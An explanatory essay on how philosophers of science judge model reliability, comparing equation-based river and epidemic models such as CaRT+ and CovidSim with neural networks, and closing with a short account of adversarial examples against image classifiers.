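# The reliability of scientific models in the age of AI, and what philosophy of science contributes to judging it

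## What a scientific model is and what it means to call one reliable

A scientific model represents some part of the world. It can be a wooden ship in a towing tank, a strain of mice, a set of equations or a computer program. Scientists use models to forecast, to explain and to decide what to do, and each use requires some reason to rely on the model. Until recently, most models that made numerical predictions consisted of equations, and the people who wrote them could say what each term stood for. Many are now neural networks, whose internal numbers are set by a computer to fit data. Philosophers of science, who study how evidence and reasoning support scientific conclusions, ask what makes it reasonable to rely on either kind of model.

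### Two models of a river

Hydrologists want to predict how much water a river will carry each day, given the weather. A model's target system is the part of the world it is supposed to describe or predict. Here, the target system is a catchment, the land that drains to one point on the river. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (Xia, 2026) compared two ways of making the prediction.

One model, CaRT+, treats the catchment as a set of connected stores, including snow, a surface layer, the root zone of the soil and groundwater. Rain and melting snow fill the stores, equations determine how fast water drains or evaporates from each one, and the total amount of water has to balance. The equations contain parameters, which are numbers that someone must set before the model can predict anything. CaRT+ has 35 of them for each catchment, such as the capacity of the hollows in the ground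 that fill before water runs off. GR4J, a much smaller model of the same type that *QDeepGR4J* (2025) combines with neural networks, has two stores and four parameters.

The other is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries a set of internal numbers forward from one day to the next. It receives the same daily rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation as CaRT+, and the same description of each catchment, but contains no equation for soil or snow. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) treats the network's learnable weights as its parameters, and a standard network of the size Xia used has about 300,000 of them. CaRT+ also relies on a neural network, because Xia used a separate one to assign each catchment its 35 parameters, but after that the equations make all the daily calculations.

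Xia scored both models with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the observed flow from its mean. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the mean flow scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The table gives the median score across catchments for 2011 to 2019, years whose data were not used to fit either model.

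| Test | CaRT+ | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 602 catchments | 0.863 | 0.869 |
| United States, 593 catchments | 0.765 | 0.751 |
| Australia, 505 catchments | 0.778 | 0.762 |
| Australia, dry years only | 0.452 | 0.520 |
| Australia, 56 catchments absent from fitting | 0.614 | 0.692 |

The two models score nearly the same on the first three rows. When Xia averaged the predictions of three separately trained copies of each model, the network moved slightly ahead on all three continents. The medians also don't show how poorly the models did at some sites. At Hebden Beck, a British stream, the network predicted winter peaks that never occurred and scored −6.8. At Blackwater Creek in Florida, a catchment not used in fitting, both models failed badly, with CaRT+ scoring −35 and the network −17.

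A hydrologist needs some justification for using one of these models to forecast next year's flows. More test scores would help, but the hydrologist cannot tell from a score alone how much error is tolerable or whether next year will resemble the test years. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, Beisbart (2026) asks more generally whether people are justified in basing beliefs on AI outputs and, if so, what justifies them. Beisbart assigns this question to philosophy and not only to empirical science because words like "knowledge" and "justification" have direct implications for what one ought to believe.

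Beisbart's leading example is AlphaFold 2, a neural network that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of these predictions are highly accurate, and Beisbart thinks it fair to say that this record justifies believing the next prediction. Many philosophers would agree because of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Others hesitate because of the network's opacity, meaning that users do not know everything about how it works that bears on whether to believe its predictions. Either way, the record supports the next prediction only if the next protein is relevantly similar to those biologists have already checked.

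### Training and testing a neural network

A neural network is a large function made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Its output is g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is the constant and g is the curve. This output becomes an input to units in the next layer, so the weight between two units sets how much the first affects the second. Training sets the weights and the constants. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) reports that a typical machine-learning model has millions of weights and the largest have trillions.

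Training is the procedure that sets them. For the river network it runs roughly like this:

1. The computer starts from random weights, takes in a stretch of past weather and calculates a flow for each day.
2. It compares these flows with the measured ones and condenses the mismatch into a single number, the loss. A common choice is the average squared error.
3. For every weight it works out the slope of the loss, that is, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. It then moves the weight a small step the other way: new weight = old weight − step size × slope.
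4. It repeats this over the whole record, many times, until the loss stops improving.

Hydrologists set the parameters of equation-based models by a similar search, which they call calibration. The two searches differ in how many parameters they can adjust and in whether anyone can say what a given parameter represents.

A low training loss shows that a network fits its training data, but this is weak evidence that it is reliable, because a network with enough weights can fit pure noise. Modellers therefore keep some data out of training and test the finished model on them. Xia trained on the years 1989 to 2008, used 2009 and 2010 to choose which version of each model to keep, and held out 2011 to 2019 for testing. This separation is hard to maintain. Xia reports adopting one feature of CaRT+, its treatment of snow in Britain, after seeing results for the test years, and confirming it on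 earlier data only afterwards.

*Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains why it helps to keep test cases out of training. Suppose that every case is drawn from the same data distribution, which fixes how often each combination of input and correct answer turns up, and that no draw affects any other. Such sampling is called independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Under this assumption, the share of held-out cases that a model gets right is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on future cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, the chance that an estimate from N test cases misses the true accuracy by δ or more is at most 2e^(−2Nδ²). For 1,000 cases and a margin of five percentage points, that chance is under 1.4%.

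The guarantee no longer holds if the modeller uses the test set to choose between models, since the chosen model may have scored best by luck on those particular cases. Strictly, then, a test set can be used only once. The guarantee also doesn't cover cases from a different distribution, and river data fit the i.i.d. assumption poorly. Today's flow depends on yesterday's, so nine years of daily readings contain far fewer than 3,287 independent cases. If the climate is drifting, the years also don't all come from the same distribution. The table's row for dry years gives some idea of how much a change in distribution can matter.

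### Accuracy, reliability, truth and understanding

People who call a model "good" may mean any of four things. The model may be accurate on past cases, which means its outputs fit observations already made. It may be reliable, which means it tends to give sufficiently accurate outputs across a stated range of uses, including future ones. Its assumptions may be true, which means the target system is as the model describes it. Or it may give its user understanding, which means the user grasps why the target behaves as it does and can say what would happen if something changed.

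A tank of water shows how these differ. Each day, a hole at the bottom releases a tenth of the water in the tank, and a second hole, higher up, releases half of any water above 50 millimetres. A hydrologist has records only from dry years, when the water never rose that high, and writes a model with one hole: outflow = 0.1 × storage.

This model is perfectly accurate on every past case. It is also reliable for storage up to 50 millimetres, but badly wrong above that. At 90 millimetres it predicts an outflow of 9, while the tank releases 9 + 20 = 29. Its assumption of a single hole is false, but its user still understands why the outflow shrinks by a tenth on each day without rain. A table of the recorded storages and outflows would be just as accurate on past cases but would not give that understanding. Someone who knew about both holes, but set the lower one to release a fifth of the storage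 instead of a tenth, would have the right structure but predict double the true outflow in every dry spell.

Something close to this happens in practice. HBV, a widely used river model with 15 parameters, has a fast outlet that opens only when one of its stores passes a threshold. Janssen and Yang (2026), in *Beware of complexity bias*, fitted HBV to 401 American catchments. HBV scored higher on the data used for fitting than a well-known LSTM had scored on its test data, although this comparison favors HBV because models usually score better on data they were fitted to. On unseen events, HBV's performance fell sharply. A drop this large is odd for a model with 15 parameters and thousands of observations.

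Janssen and Yang suspect that calibration favours parameter values that keep more parts of the model active, which gives it more freedom to fit noise. Raising the temperature below which precipitation counts as snow, for example, brings the snow equations into play more often. They tested the idea on artificial data generated by HBV, for which they knew the true parameter values, and found that calibration did bias the estimates. Changing conditions in the real catchments may also explain part of the fall. If they are right, a parameter labelled "threshold temperature" can take a value that has little to do with snow, so physical labels are weaker evidence than they seem. Xia notes that CaRT+'s parameters still need checking against independent estimates, and its internal flows against measurements of soil moisture, groundwater and evaporation.

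A model can be reliable without being true. Scorzato (2024) points out in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that scientists tested Newton's laws for over two centuries before discovering that the laws do not always hold. Engineers still use them within a range of conditions that physicists can now state.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding can also survive false assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry *Models in Science* discusses toy models, which are drastically simplified models such as the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey. They usually predict poorly and seem to serve other aims. Catherine Elgin holds that such models give understanding because of their falsehood, which helps to bring out what matters. Michael Strevens holds that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation, and that a model may distort only what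 makes no difference to the outcome. The tank fits Strevens's account well, because the missing hole plays no part in dry spells and so its absence doesn't harm our understanding of them. The tank does not refute Elgin, whose better examples are models like the ideal gas, which are central to a whole field.

### Statistical and systematic uncertainty

Even a model that suits its task will be somewhat wrong, and the kind of error matters. Scorzato uses the traditional distinction between statistical and systematic uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from errors whose probability distribution is known, such as the scatter in a well-studied instrument's readings. Systematic uncertainty is everything else, including bias in the data, a wrong model, and even random noise if nobody knows its distribution.

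More data reduces random error but not systematic error. Averaging 100 independent readings of a river gauge reduces a 2% scatter to 0.2%, but if the gauge reads 5% too high, the average of a million readings is still 5% too high. Xia found a systematic error in one version of a standard American dataset, which records most of a day's rain on the following day. No amount of such data would reveal the true delay between rain and flood.

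Errors can come from the measurements, the model, the approximations made in solving it, and the fitting of its parameters. Scorzato classes errors from the model and the approximations as purely systematic, while those from measurement and fitting can be systematic, random, or both. At Castle Creek in South Dakota, CaRT+ predicted 2.7 times the observed volume of water because much of the water drains into an aquifer, which is not apparent from the description of the catchment. Xia tried averaging 32 runs with slightly altered catchment descriptions. At one setting, this raised the median score on American catchments not used in fitting from 0.674 to 0.704, but six of the nine worst failures stayed below zero at every setting.

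Estimating a systematic error requires a further assumption about its source, which may also be wrong. Scorzato thinks this is true of both equation-based and machine-learning models. Since every error estimate depends on assumptions, it is useful to ask which ones a scientist has grounds to accept.

### Adequacy for purpose

The definition of reliability above leaves open what counts as "sufficiently accurate" and which uses belong in "a stated range of uses", and the model alone can't settle either question. The philosopher Wendy Parker has built an account of model evaluation around this point. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, notes that a model's quality can be understood as accurate and comprehensive representation, as relevant similarity to the target, or as fitness for purpose, which is the view Parker has developed and defended. On this view, a model is adequate for a purpose,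 in a given type of use, if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the purpose. The type of use includes who uses the model, by what method and in what circumstances. For example, a flood model that takes two days to run may represent the river very well but be useless for issuing a warning for tomorrow.

On this view, whether CaRT+ or the LSTM is the better model depends on what it is used for. The evidence favors the LSTM for planning Australian water supply in dry years, because in the median catchment it overestimated flow in those years by 7%, while CaRT+ overestimated it by 17%. For daily flow on gauged American rivers, a single CaRT+ model did slightly better.

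Some climate models in CMIP6, a recent international comparison, implied far more future warming than decades of earlier research had. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* recounts that climate scientists gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. This practice is easier to defend if a model is judged by its adequacy for a particular estimate rather than as good or bad overall.

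The approach assumes that whoever evaluates a model knows what it is for. In 2026 Jacqueline Mae Wallis challenged extending it to data models, the corrected and tidied versions of raw observations that scientists work with. Using an example from microbiome research, Wallis argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool of evaluation when one group produces the data and another uses them. The problem could arise with the misdated American rainfall data, since a one-day shift hardly matters to someone adding up a year's rain but matters a great deal to someone predicting tomorrow's flow. The person predicting flow can judge the data only by finding out how the group that produced them assigned rain to days.

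## How equation-based models are checked

Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes the standard three-part routine that weather forecasters, engineers and others who depend on simulations use to decide whether to trust one. Verification checks whether the computer solves the model's equations correctly. Validation checks whether those equations describe the target system well enough for the purpose. Uncertainty quantification estimates how much the output could vary because nobody knows the inputs exactly. Practitioners call a simulation that passes all three "actionable", meaning that people can base decisions on it within limits they understand.

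### Verification

Many equations in science have no exact solution that anyone can write down. A computer approximates the solution by dividing time and space into small steps and working forward from one to the next, which introduces error even if the equations are perfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) divides verification into code verification, which checks that the program carries out the intended procedure, and solution verification, which checks that the procedure comes close to the equations' true solution.

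To check that a program solves its equations correctly, modellers can run it on a simplified problem that has an exact solution, or repeat a calculation with finer steps and see whether the answers converge. Both checks can be shown with a tank that holds 100 millimetres of water and drains at a rate proportional to what is left, dS/dt = −kS, with k = 0.1 per day. The exact solution is S = 100e^(−0.1t), which gives 36.79 millimetres after ten days. A program that updates once a day multiplies by 0.9 each time and gives 34.87. Half-day steps give 35.85 and quarter-day steps 36.32. The error roughly halves each time the step is halved, as it should with this method, and if it did not, the programmer would look for a bug.

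Scientists mostly write simulations for problems without exact solutions, so comparing a program's results with exact solutions tests only the easier cases. Code verification is also limited, because a typical scientific program has more than 100 million possible paths through its instructions, too many to test, as John Symons and Jack Horner point out. They argue that programming mistakes aren't distributed like random measurement errors, so testing a sample of the paths reveals little about the rest.

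### Validation

Validation mainly means comparing the model's output with observations. Where observations are scarce, modellers may also test parts of the model against laboratory experiments. Bokulich and Oreskes (2017), in *Models in the Geosciences*, reproduce a list of 13 validation procedures compiled by the ecological modeller Edward Rykiel. In one, experts try to tell the model's output from real data, and in another, modellers feed in extreme conditions and watch for absurd results. Rykiel holds that the modeller must first state the model's purpose, the performance it has to reach and the context in which it will be used.

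A good match between a model and observations is harder to interpret if modellers have calibrated, or tuned, the model, because the match may show only that they tuned it well. Climate scientists writing at RealClimate (2016) note that anyone who gives more weight to models that match observations needs to know whether the match came from tuning or from the basic physics.

A strict rule would forbid using the same data both to tune a model and to support it. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The diversity of model tuning practices in climate science*, show that a standard statistical test breaks this rule in one climate example, but they don't think such cases are necessarily alarming. They find that cross-validation preserves part of the rule. The modeller leaves out some of the data, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing part, and then repeats the procedure with a different part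 left out. Each observation is used for both fitting and testing, but never for both in the same round.

### Uncertainty quantification

To quantify uncertainty, modellers give each uncertain input a range of plausible values, run the model many times with different combinations, and treat the spread of outputs as the uncertainty of the prediction. They then use sensitivity analysis to work out which inputs caused the spread.

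The simplest sensitivity analysis varies one input at a time, so it can miss effects that depend on other inputs. In the tank with two holes, changing the size of the upper hole makes no difference while the water stays below it, so an analyst who tested it only when the water was low would call it unimportant. A global analysis varies all the inputs together and calculates each one's first-order Sobol index, Sᵢ = Vᵢ/V, where V is the output's total variance and Vᵢ is the part due to input i alone. If the output is 3a + b, and a and b vary independently with a variance of 1 each, the total variance is 9 + 1 = 10, so a has an index of 0.9 and b has an index of 0.1. When inputs interact, the indices add up to less than 1.

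Trying three values of each input in every combination takes 59,049 runs of the model for 10 inputs and more than a billion for 19.

### CovidSim

CovidSim is an epidemic simulation that Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London adapted from a model of pandemic flu. It simulates people who meet at home, school, university and work, with explicit rules for how infection passes between them. The British government relied partly on CovidSim in March and April 2020, when it turned towards suppressing the virus.

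The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had set up an initiative to support pandemic modelling. A team including Peter Coveney of University College London and Wouter Edeling of CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, examined the model for the initiative and published the results in 2021. The team counted 940 parameters in the code. According to Highfield, who has written with Coveney, Ferguson did not know how many there were.

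The team first tried to reproduce the predictions in Report 9, the Imperial group's influential paper. The original code gave exactly the published numbers on one cloud service but not on a Linux machine. The team did not pursue the discrepancy because nobody supported that version any longer. They did most of their work on the newer open-source code.

Many of the 940 parameters, such as those for vaccination, were not used in the COVID-19 simulations. The team chose 60 to examine, with advice from the Imperial group. They set two limits for each parameter from data or expert judgement and treated every value between them as equally likely. Their sampling method starts with very few values of each parameter and fits a surface to the resulting outputs. It then tests extra values and repeatedly adds them where the surface predicts worst. Only 19 parameters needed extra values, and the final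 analysis varied those 19, using 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios.

Both scenarios combined case isolation, household quarantine, social distancing, and school and university closures. Distancing and closures switched on when weekly intensive care admissions passed one threshold and off when they fell below another. The relative spread in the table is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the inputs or over the times at which the team recorded deaths.

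| | Stricter scenario | Looser scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People each case infects at the start | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Weekly admissions that switch measures on / off | 60 / 15 | 400 / 300 |
| Relative spread of inputs | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Relative spread of predicted deaths | 0.610 | 0.387 |
| Amplification (second spread ÷ first) | 3.13 | 1.99 |
| Variance due to the top three parameters | about 50% | about 67% |

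The three most influential parameters were the latent period (when an infected person cannot yet infect others), the assumed effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before a suspected case starts isolating. The latent period mattered most early in the epidemic, and only briefly.

Report 9 had predicted 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario, and the newer code gave 9,500 with the same settings. The mean of the team's runs was almost double that, and some unlikely outcomes were five to six times higher than Report 9's figure. In the looser scenario, a single run with the standard settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but the same model could reach that number in under 200 days with other plausible inputs.

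Even these wide ranges did not match the real British death count well. The stricter scenario clearly predicted too few deaths, while the looser one came closer. In both, the simulated epidemic grew too slowly at first, so the team inferred that the real one had begun earlier than Report 9 assumed. Adjusting the intensive-care thresholds did not solve the problem.

The ranges were too narrow partly because they covered only uncertainty about the parameters. The team wrote the predicted deaths as q(ξ, M, S), where ξ stands for the parameters, M for the structure of the model and S for the scenario. Their mean prediction was ∫ q(ξ, M, S) p(ξ) dξ, which averages over the parameters but holds M and S fixed. If the model leaves out a way the disease spreads, or starts the epidemic on the wrong date, varying the parameters will not reveal the error. The simulated policies were also only the closest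 available match to what Britain did, so the comparison tested the model and the scenario together.

Whether CovidSim failed validation depends on what people wanted to use it for. Report 9 mainly concluded that Britain would need several measures at once, and it also showed that doing nothing would be disastrous. It did not claim that its settings would match deaths over the following months. An error of a factor of two matters less for its main conclusion than for deciding how many hospital beds to prepare. Coveney told the University of Amsterdam (2020) that the Imperial group "did the best job possible under the circumstances", but recommended that forecasters always run such models many times.

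### Why it helps that parameters mean something

The team could cut the parameters from 940 to 19 because people knew what each one stood for. An epidemiologist can judge which latent periods are plausible and rule out an hour or a year. Coveney told Highfield that even a parameter modellers have to tune "at least … represents something mechanistic". When modellers trace much of the spread in predictions to the delay before isolation, health officials know what to measure next. Experts can't interpret a neural network's weights in this way, though in 2026 Edeling and Coveney proposed a way to put error bars on some network predictions.

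The ranges are still judgements. The team set the limits for one household contact rate at 20% around the default, which experts considered reasonable, but acknowledged that 15% would have been just as defensible. This is partly why they reported the amplification factor, which compares the spread of the outputs with whatever spread the analyst assumed for the inputs.

A parameter can also come to represent more than its name suggests. River models often include a parameter for the roughness of the bed, which should depend on the size of the grains. Bokulich and Oreskes report that modellers often raise it far above what the grain size justifies where tributaries join. The models' one-dimensional equations leave out some of the turbulence at the junction, and extra roughness has a similar effect on the flow. The adjustment is reasonable, but the value no longer reflects only roughness, and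 it could mislead anyone who copied it into a more detailed model.

Tracing an error to its source is harder in a larger model. Climate modellers compare their models with one another partly to trace errors, and O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, asks why they still find it difficult. One explanation, from the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, is that the components of a climate model interact so strongly that scientists cannot manage them one at a time.

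### Support from outside the model

Some reasons for trusting an equation-based model don't depend on its output. Physicists have measured gravitational acceleration and the latent heat of water independently of any flood, so a hydrologist should not adjust them to fit a river record. Whole equations can also be supported by independent evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Science* explains that climate models simulate large-scale movements of air and ocean with the equations of fluid dynamics, which engineers and physicists have tested in many other settings.

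Scientists can also test a model on cases they can observe before applying it to one they can't. John Hutchinson and Mariano Garcia wanted to know whether *Tyrannosaurus* could run fast. They tested their model of muscles and limbs on living alligators and chickens, then used it to calculate that an adult *Tyrannosaurus* would have needed an unreasonably large mass of leg muscle to run fast. The tests on living animals support the mechanics in the model, but they can't confirm its assumptions about the dinosaur's body.

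Established theory can help define a model's domain of applicability, the range of conditions under which its outputs are supposed to hold. Newtonian mechanics, for example, has a relative error of roughly v²/c² for an object moving at speed v, where c is the speed of light. For a spacecraft travelling at 17 kilometres per second, that is about three parts in a billion. An engineer who knows the speed can therefore tell in advance that the error will be negligible.

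Few models of natural systems have such a clear boundary. The hydrologist Chin-Fu Tsang proposed validating a model for a particular process, site or range of conditions, but noted that the range depends on how much error people will accept. The science behind a model can also have gaps. Early models of the ozone layer left out certain reactions between gases and particles because chemists understood them poorly and thought them unimportant. The models badly underestimated how fast ozone would disappear, and the Antarctic ozone hole surprised scientists.

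### Can anyone verify a model of nature?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. They used "verify" in its ordinary sense, to show that something is true. Suppose someone says they will stay home and write if it rains, but when it rains they go out because their mother has died. Their statement was incomplete rather than false, because it did not allow for everything that could interfere. Only formal systems such as mathematics are closed to such interference. A groundwater model is open because nobody can measure the properties of every block of rock, and even the measurements people can make depend on assumptions.

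If an equation-based model fails a test, the modeller may not be able to tell which assumption was wrong. If it passes, a different model might have passed too, or two errors may have cancelled out. Concluding that the model is true because it passed is the fallacy of affirming the consequent: if the model is true, we will observe this; we observe this; therefore the model is true.

Many modellers reply that they use "verification" and "validation" in a weaker sense. For them, verification concerns only the mathematics. Oreskes and colleagues agree that comparing a program with exact solutions is a critical step, though they would call it benchmarking. Rykiel (1996) takes validation to mean that a model is acceptable for its intended use, but found the ecological literature divided between people who considered validation essential and people who considered it impossible. The hydrologists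 John Bredehoeft and Leonard Konikow warned in *Ground-water models* (1993) that the public takes "validated" to mean "correct", whatever caveats modellers add.

The logical argument also applies to every general claim about nature, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, so it gives no special reason to distrust computer models. Their evidence about practice gives a stronger reason for doubt. Hydrologists often tune a model to the first part of a record and test it on the second. The model usually does badly on the second part, so they adjust it again, and the second part becomes more tuning data. Oreskes and colleagues call the resulting fit "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five post-audits, studies that return years later to compare a forecast with what happened. None of the five models had predicted the future accurately, either because modellers had misunderstood the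 system or because conditions had changed. Groundwater modellers get far less feedback than weather forecasters, who can check their predictions every day. Five is a small sample, but it is enough to show that meeting the older standard never guaranteed accurate forecasts.

Oreskes and colleagues think that observations can confirm a model by degrees, and that varied successes count for more than repeated similar ones. But they consider models mainly useful for guiding further research, for example by showing where more data would help. The CovidSim team were more willing to use models for forecasting. In CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, they said their results were "not a reason to disregard modelling" but a reason to report a range of outcomes with probabilities. The disagreement is partly about what decision-makers should do in the meantime, since a government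 in an epidemic has to act on some expectation about the future. Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, though CovidSim's ranges were too narrow.

### Tuning, and trust built from practice

Winsberg doubts that verification and validation are as separate as the routine suggests. Modellers choose equations partly because a computer can handle them, and sometimes choose them so that one error will cancel another. In the draining tank example, a modeller who uses one-day steps and tunes k to the real tank will get 0.095 instead of the true 0.1. The program then matches the tank exactly at the end of every day, because the error in k cancels the error from the one-day steps. Switching to more accurate half-day steps without retuning k would make the forecast worse, giving 37.7 millimetres after ten days instead of 36.8.

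Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss argue that simulation raises no new philosophical problem. In their view, it is up to mathematics to determine whether the computer's solution is close enough to the true one, and the question of whether the model represents its target also arises for models on paper. Winsberg replies that in practice mathematics alone cannot settle how close the solution is. It can for the tank, because the exact solution is available, but no exact solution is available for a climate model, so scientists have to judge the equations and the solution method together by how well the combination works.

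If neither check is enough on its own, something else must justify trust in simulations. Winsberg thinks much of the justification comes from practice, as techniques build up credentials over years of use, like laboratory instruments. For example, programmers simulating a shock wave use artificial viscosity, which means they treat the fluid as much more viscous than it is. This spreads the shock over enough of the grid for the computer to handle. The assumption is false, but it has worked across a wide range of problems, and Winsberg regards it as reliable without being true.

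Symons and Ramón Alvarado object that trust in modellers' skill does not explain how a scientist relying on an opaque simulation differs from a believer consulting an oracle. Alvarado adds that complex simulations often combine components in new ways, so the combination remains untested even if each component has a good record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in 2026, also warns against the idea that use alone can justify trust in a technique.

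Wendy Parker has suggested a more demanding test, borrowed from Deborah Mayo's work on experiments. A simulation passes if it would have been unlikely to give its result were the hypothesis false. Parker complains that modellers too often just put output and observations side by side. The one-hole model of the tank fails the test because it would fit the dry years equally well whether or not there was a second hole.

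## How neural networks depart from older modelling practice

The team that examined CovidSim could question its parameters because each one had a real-world meaning. Well before neural networks became common in science, statisticians were arguing over whether a useful model needs such parameters. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) divides the field into two cultures. Data modellers assume a form for the process that produced the data, such as a straight line plus random noise, and estimate its parameters. Algorithmic modellers treat the process as unknown and look for any function that predicts well on held-out data. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians were data modellers.

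Leo Breiman had joined the minority while working as a consultant. The US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to use a compound's mass spectrum, which records the weights of the fragments the compound breaks into, to tell whether it contained chlorine. Standard statistical methods were hard to adapt because spectra differ in length. Breiman instead used a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes–no questions. It was 95% accurate. The tree still relied on some knowledge of chemistry, since its 1,500 candidate questions came from research into how chlorine shows up in a spectrum.

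Breiman's main complaint about data models was that conclusions drawn from them describe the model's mechanism, which may not be nature's. In a simulated problem with seven dimensions, standard tests did not reject a linear model until the true relationship was extremely nonlinear. Algorithmic models were often more accurate but harder to understand. A random forest, Breiman's preferred method, grows many decision trees with some randomness in each and combines their predictions by vote. On one data set with 26 classes, a single tree got 12.4% of test cases wrong and a forest 3.4%. Breiman graded forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability, and advised statisticians to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the reasons for it.

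Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation, recalls in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that he first read Breiman's paper as an attempt to separate models that describe data from models of the process that generates them. He was unhappy with the paper's emphasis on prediction.

### Can data replace theory?

Breiman accepted that algorithmic models assume that cases are independent and come from one distribution, and he thought a data model would sometimes be the best choice. Chris Anderson, then editor in chief of *Wired*, went much further in *The End of Theory* (2008). He pointed out that Google ranked web pages without a theory of why one was better than another, and that the biologist Craig Venter had sequenced DNA from the ocean and found thousands of unknown species without knowing what they looked like. Anderson concluded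 that with enough data "correlation is enough", and that scientists could stop looking for models. CITP's *The End of Theory?* (2008), a reply from a technology policy centre at Princeton, called the essay "a new low point" for the magazine.

Scorzato objects to theory-free science on the grounds that data underdetermine theory, an argument associated with Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. Infinitely many models fit the data, however much scientists collect, and for any prediction someone might want, at least one of those models makes it.

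The draining tank shows how easy such models are to construct. Suppose a hydrologist has measured outflows of 1, 2 and 3 millimetres at storages of 10, 20 and 30. The obvious model is outflow = 0.1S, where S is the storage, and it predicts 4 at a storage of 40. But the following model fits the three measurements just as well:

outflow = 0.1S + 0.001(S − 10)(S − 20)(S − 30)

The added term is zero at every measured storage. At a storage of 40, it equals 0.001 × 30 × 20 × 10 = 6, so this model predicts an outflow of 10. Replacing 0.001 with a suitable number would give any other prediction. A fourth measurement would rule out most of these models, but the hydrologist could then build new ones that pass through all four points.

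The flexibility of neural networks strengthens the argument. Many networks are universal approximators, which means that with enough units they can match any continuous function over a bounded range to any desired accuracy. If the hydrologist adds the invented point (40, 10) to the three real ones, some set of weights fits all four. Another set fits the real points together with (40, 4). The three measurements therefore can't determine what a network predicts at 40, which also depends on its architecture, the training procedure and possibly its random starting weights.

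This refutes the idea that data alone can produce predictions. It counts less against a weaker version of Anderson's claim, that scientists can often predict well without a theory of the particular subject. The river network contains no equation for soil or snow and scores about as well as CaRT+. Its assumptions are mostly general ones about what kind of function to expect, though hydrologists chose its inputs.

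### Where Scorzato finds the differences

Scorzato compares neural networks with traditional scientific models, which include most equation-based models. Of the four sources of error described earlier, measurement error affects both kinds equally when they use the same data. Approximation error affects only some traditional models, because a computer can run a network directly but can only approximate the solutions of many equations.

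The larger differences between neural networks and older models concern errors from the model itself and from fitting its parameters. A modeller can reduce model error by adding terms, but this adds parameters, and the data needed to fit them generally grow exponentially with their number. Many neural networks predict very well despite having more weights than training cases, contrary to what this reasoning suggests. Scorzato therefore thinks it is a mistake to dismiss networks because of how many parameters they have, and compares what the two kinds of model assume.

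Traditional models rely heavily on background science, so less has to be inferred from data. A river model, for example, can take the latent heat of water as known instead of estimating it from river data. A neural network uses little background science beyond what goes into collecting its data.

Scientists also expect a parameter to keep the same value wherever it has the same meaning, and they treat a large discrepancy as a failure of the model. But people who adapt a trained network to a new task usually let its weights change freely. In Scorzato's view, the network then rests on different assumptions in each use.

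A third difference is that a neural network's outputs are sensitive to details of its training, such as its starting weights. Scorzato compares training with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that estimate quantities by taking long sequences of random steps. Scientists often can't prove that such a calculation will settle on a definite answer, but they have practical rules for telling when it has. Nobody has found a simple set of rules that makes a network's outputs independent of the details of its training.

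Scientists can usually state a traditional model's domain of applicability in measurable terms, so they can withhold a prediction when conditions fall outside it. Stating the domain of a neural network is much harder, because the modeller doesn't specify which features of the data the network relies on and often can't find out afterwards.

All of these differences have exceptions. River modellers raise the bed-roughness parameter where tributaries join, so its meaning is not constant either. Because the neural network for rivers takes in measured rainfall and temperature, a hydrologist can check whether tomorrow's weather is more extreme than any in the training data. No comparable check exists for a photograph, because its individual pixel values may all be ordinary even when the image is unlike any in the training data.

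Scorzato places two older machine-learning methods between traditional models and neural networks. Logistic regression estimates the probability that a case belongs to a class as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … and the x's are chosen features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure. The usual fitting method gives one best set of coefficients, so anyone with the same data and features will get the same model. The features can also be used to state where the model applies. Random forests likewise use a limited list of well-defined features, but their results depend on some random choices. Scorzato thinks this sensitivity is more like that of Monte Carlo methods than that of neural networks.

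### Adversarial examples

Scorzato's evidence for sensitivity includes adversarial examples, which Christian Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013. These are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but a network misclassifies them, often with a stated confidence above 99%. Scorzato is less troubled by the mistakes than by the confidence, which is clearly not a usable estimate of error.

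Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss. To make an adversarial example, an attacker usually keeps the weights fixed, calculates how the loss changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. A common test limits the change in each pixel value to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 3%.

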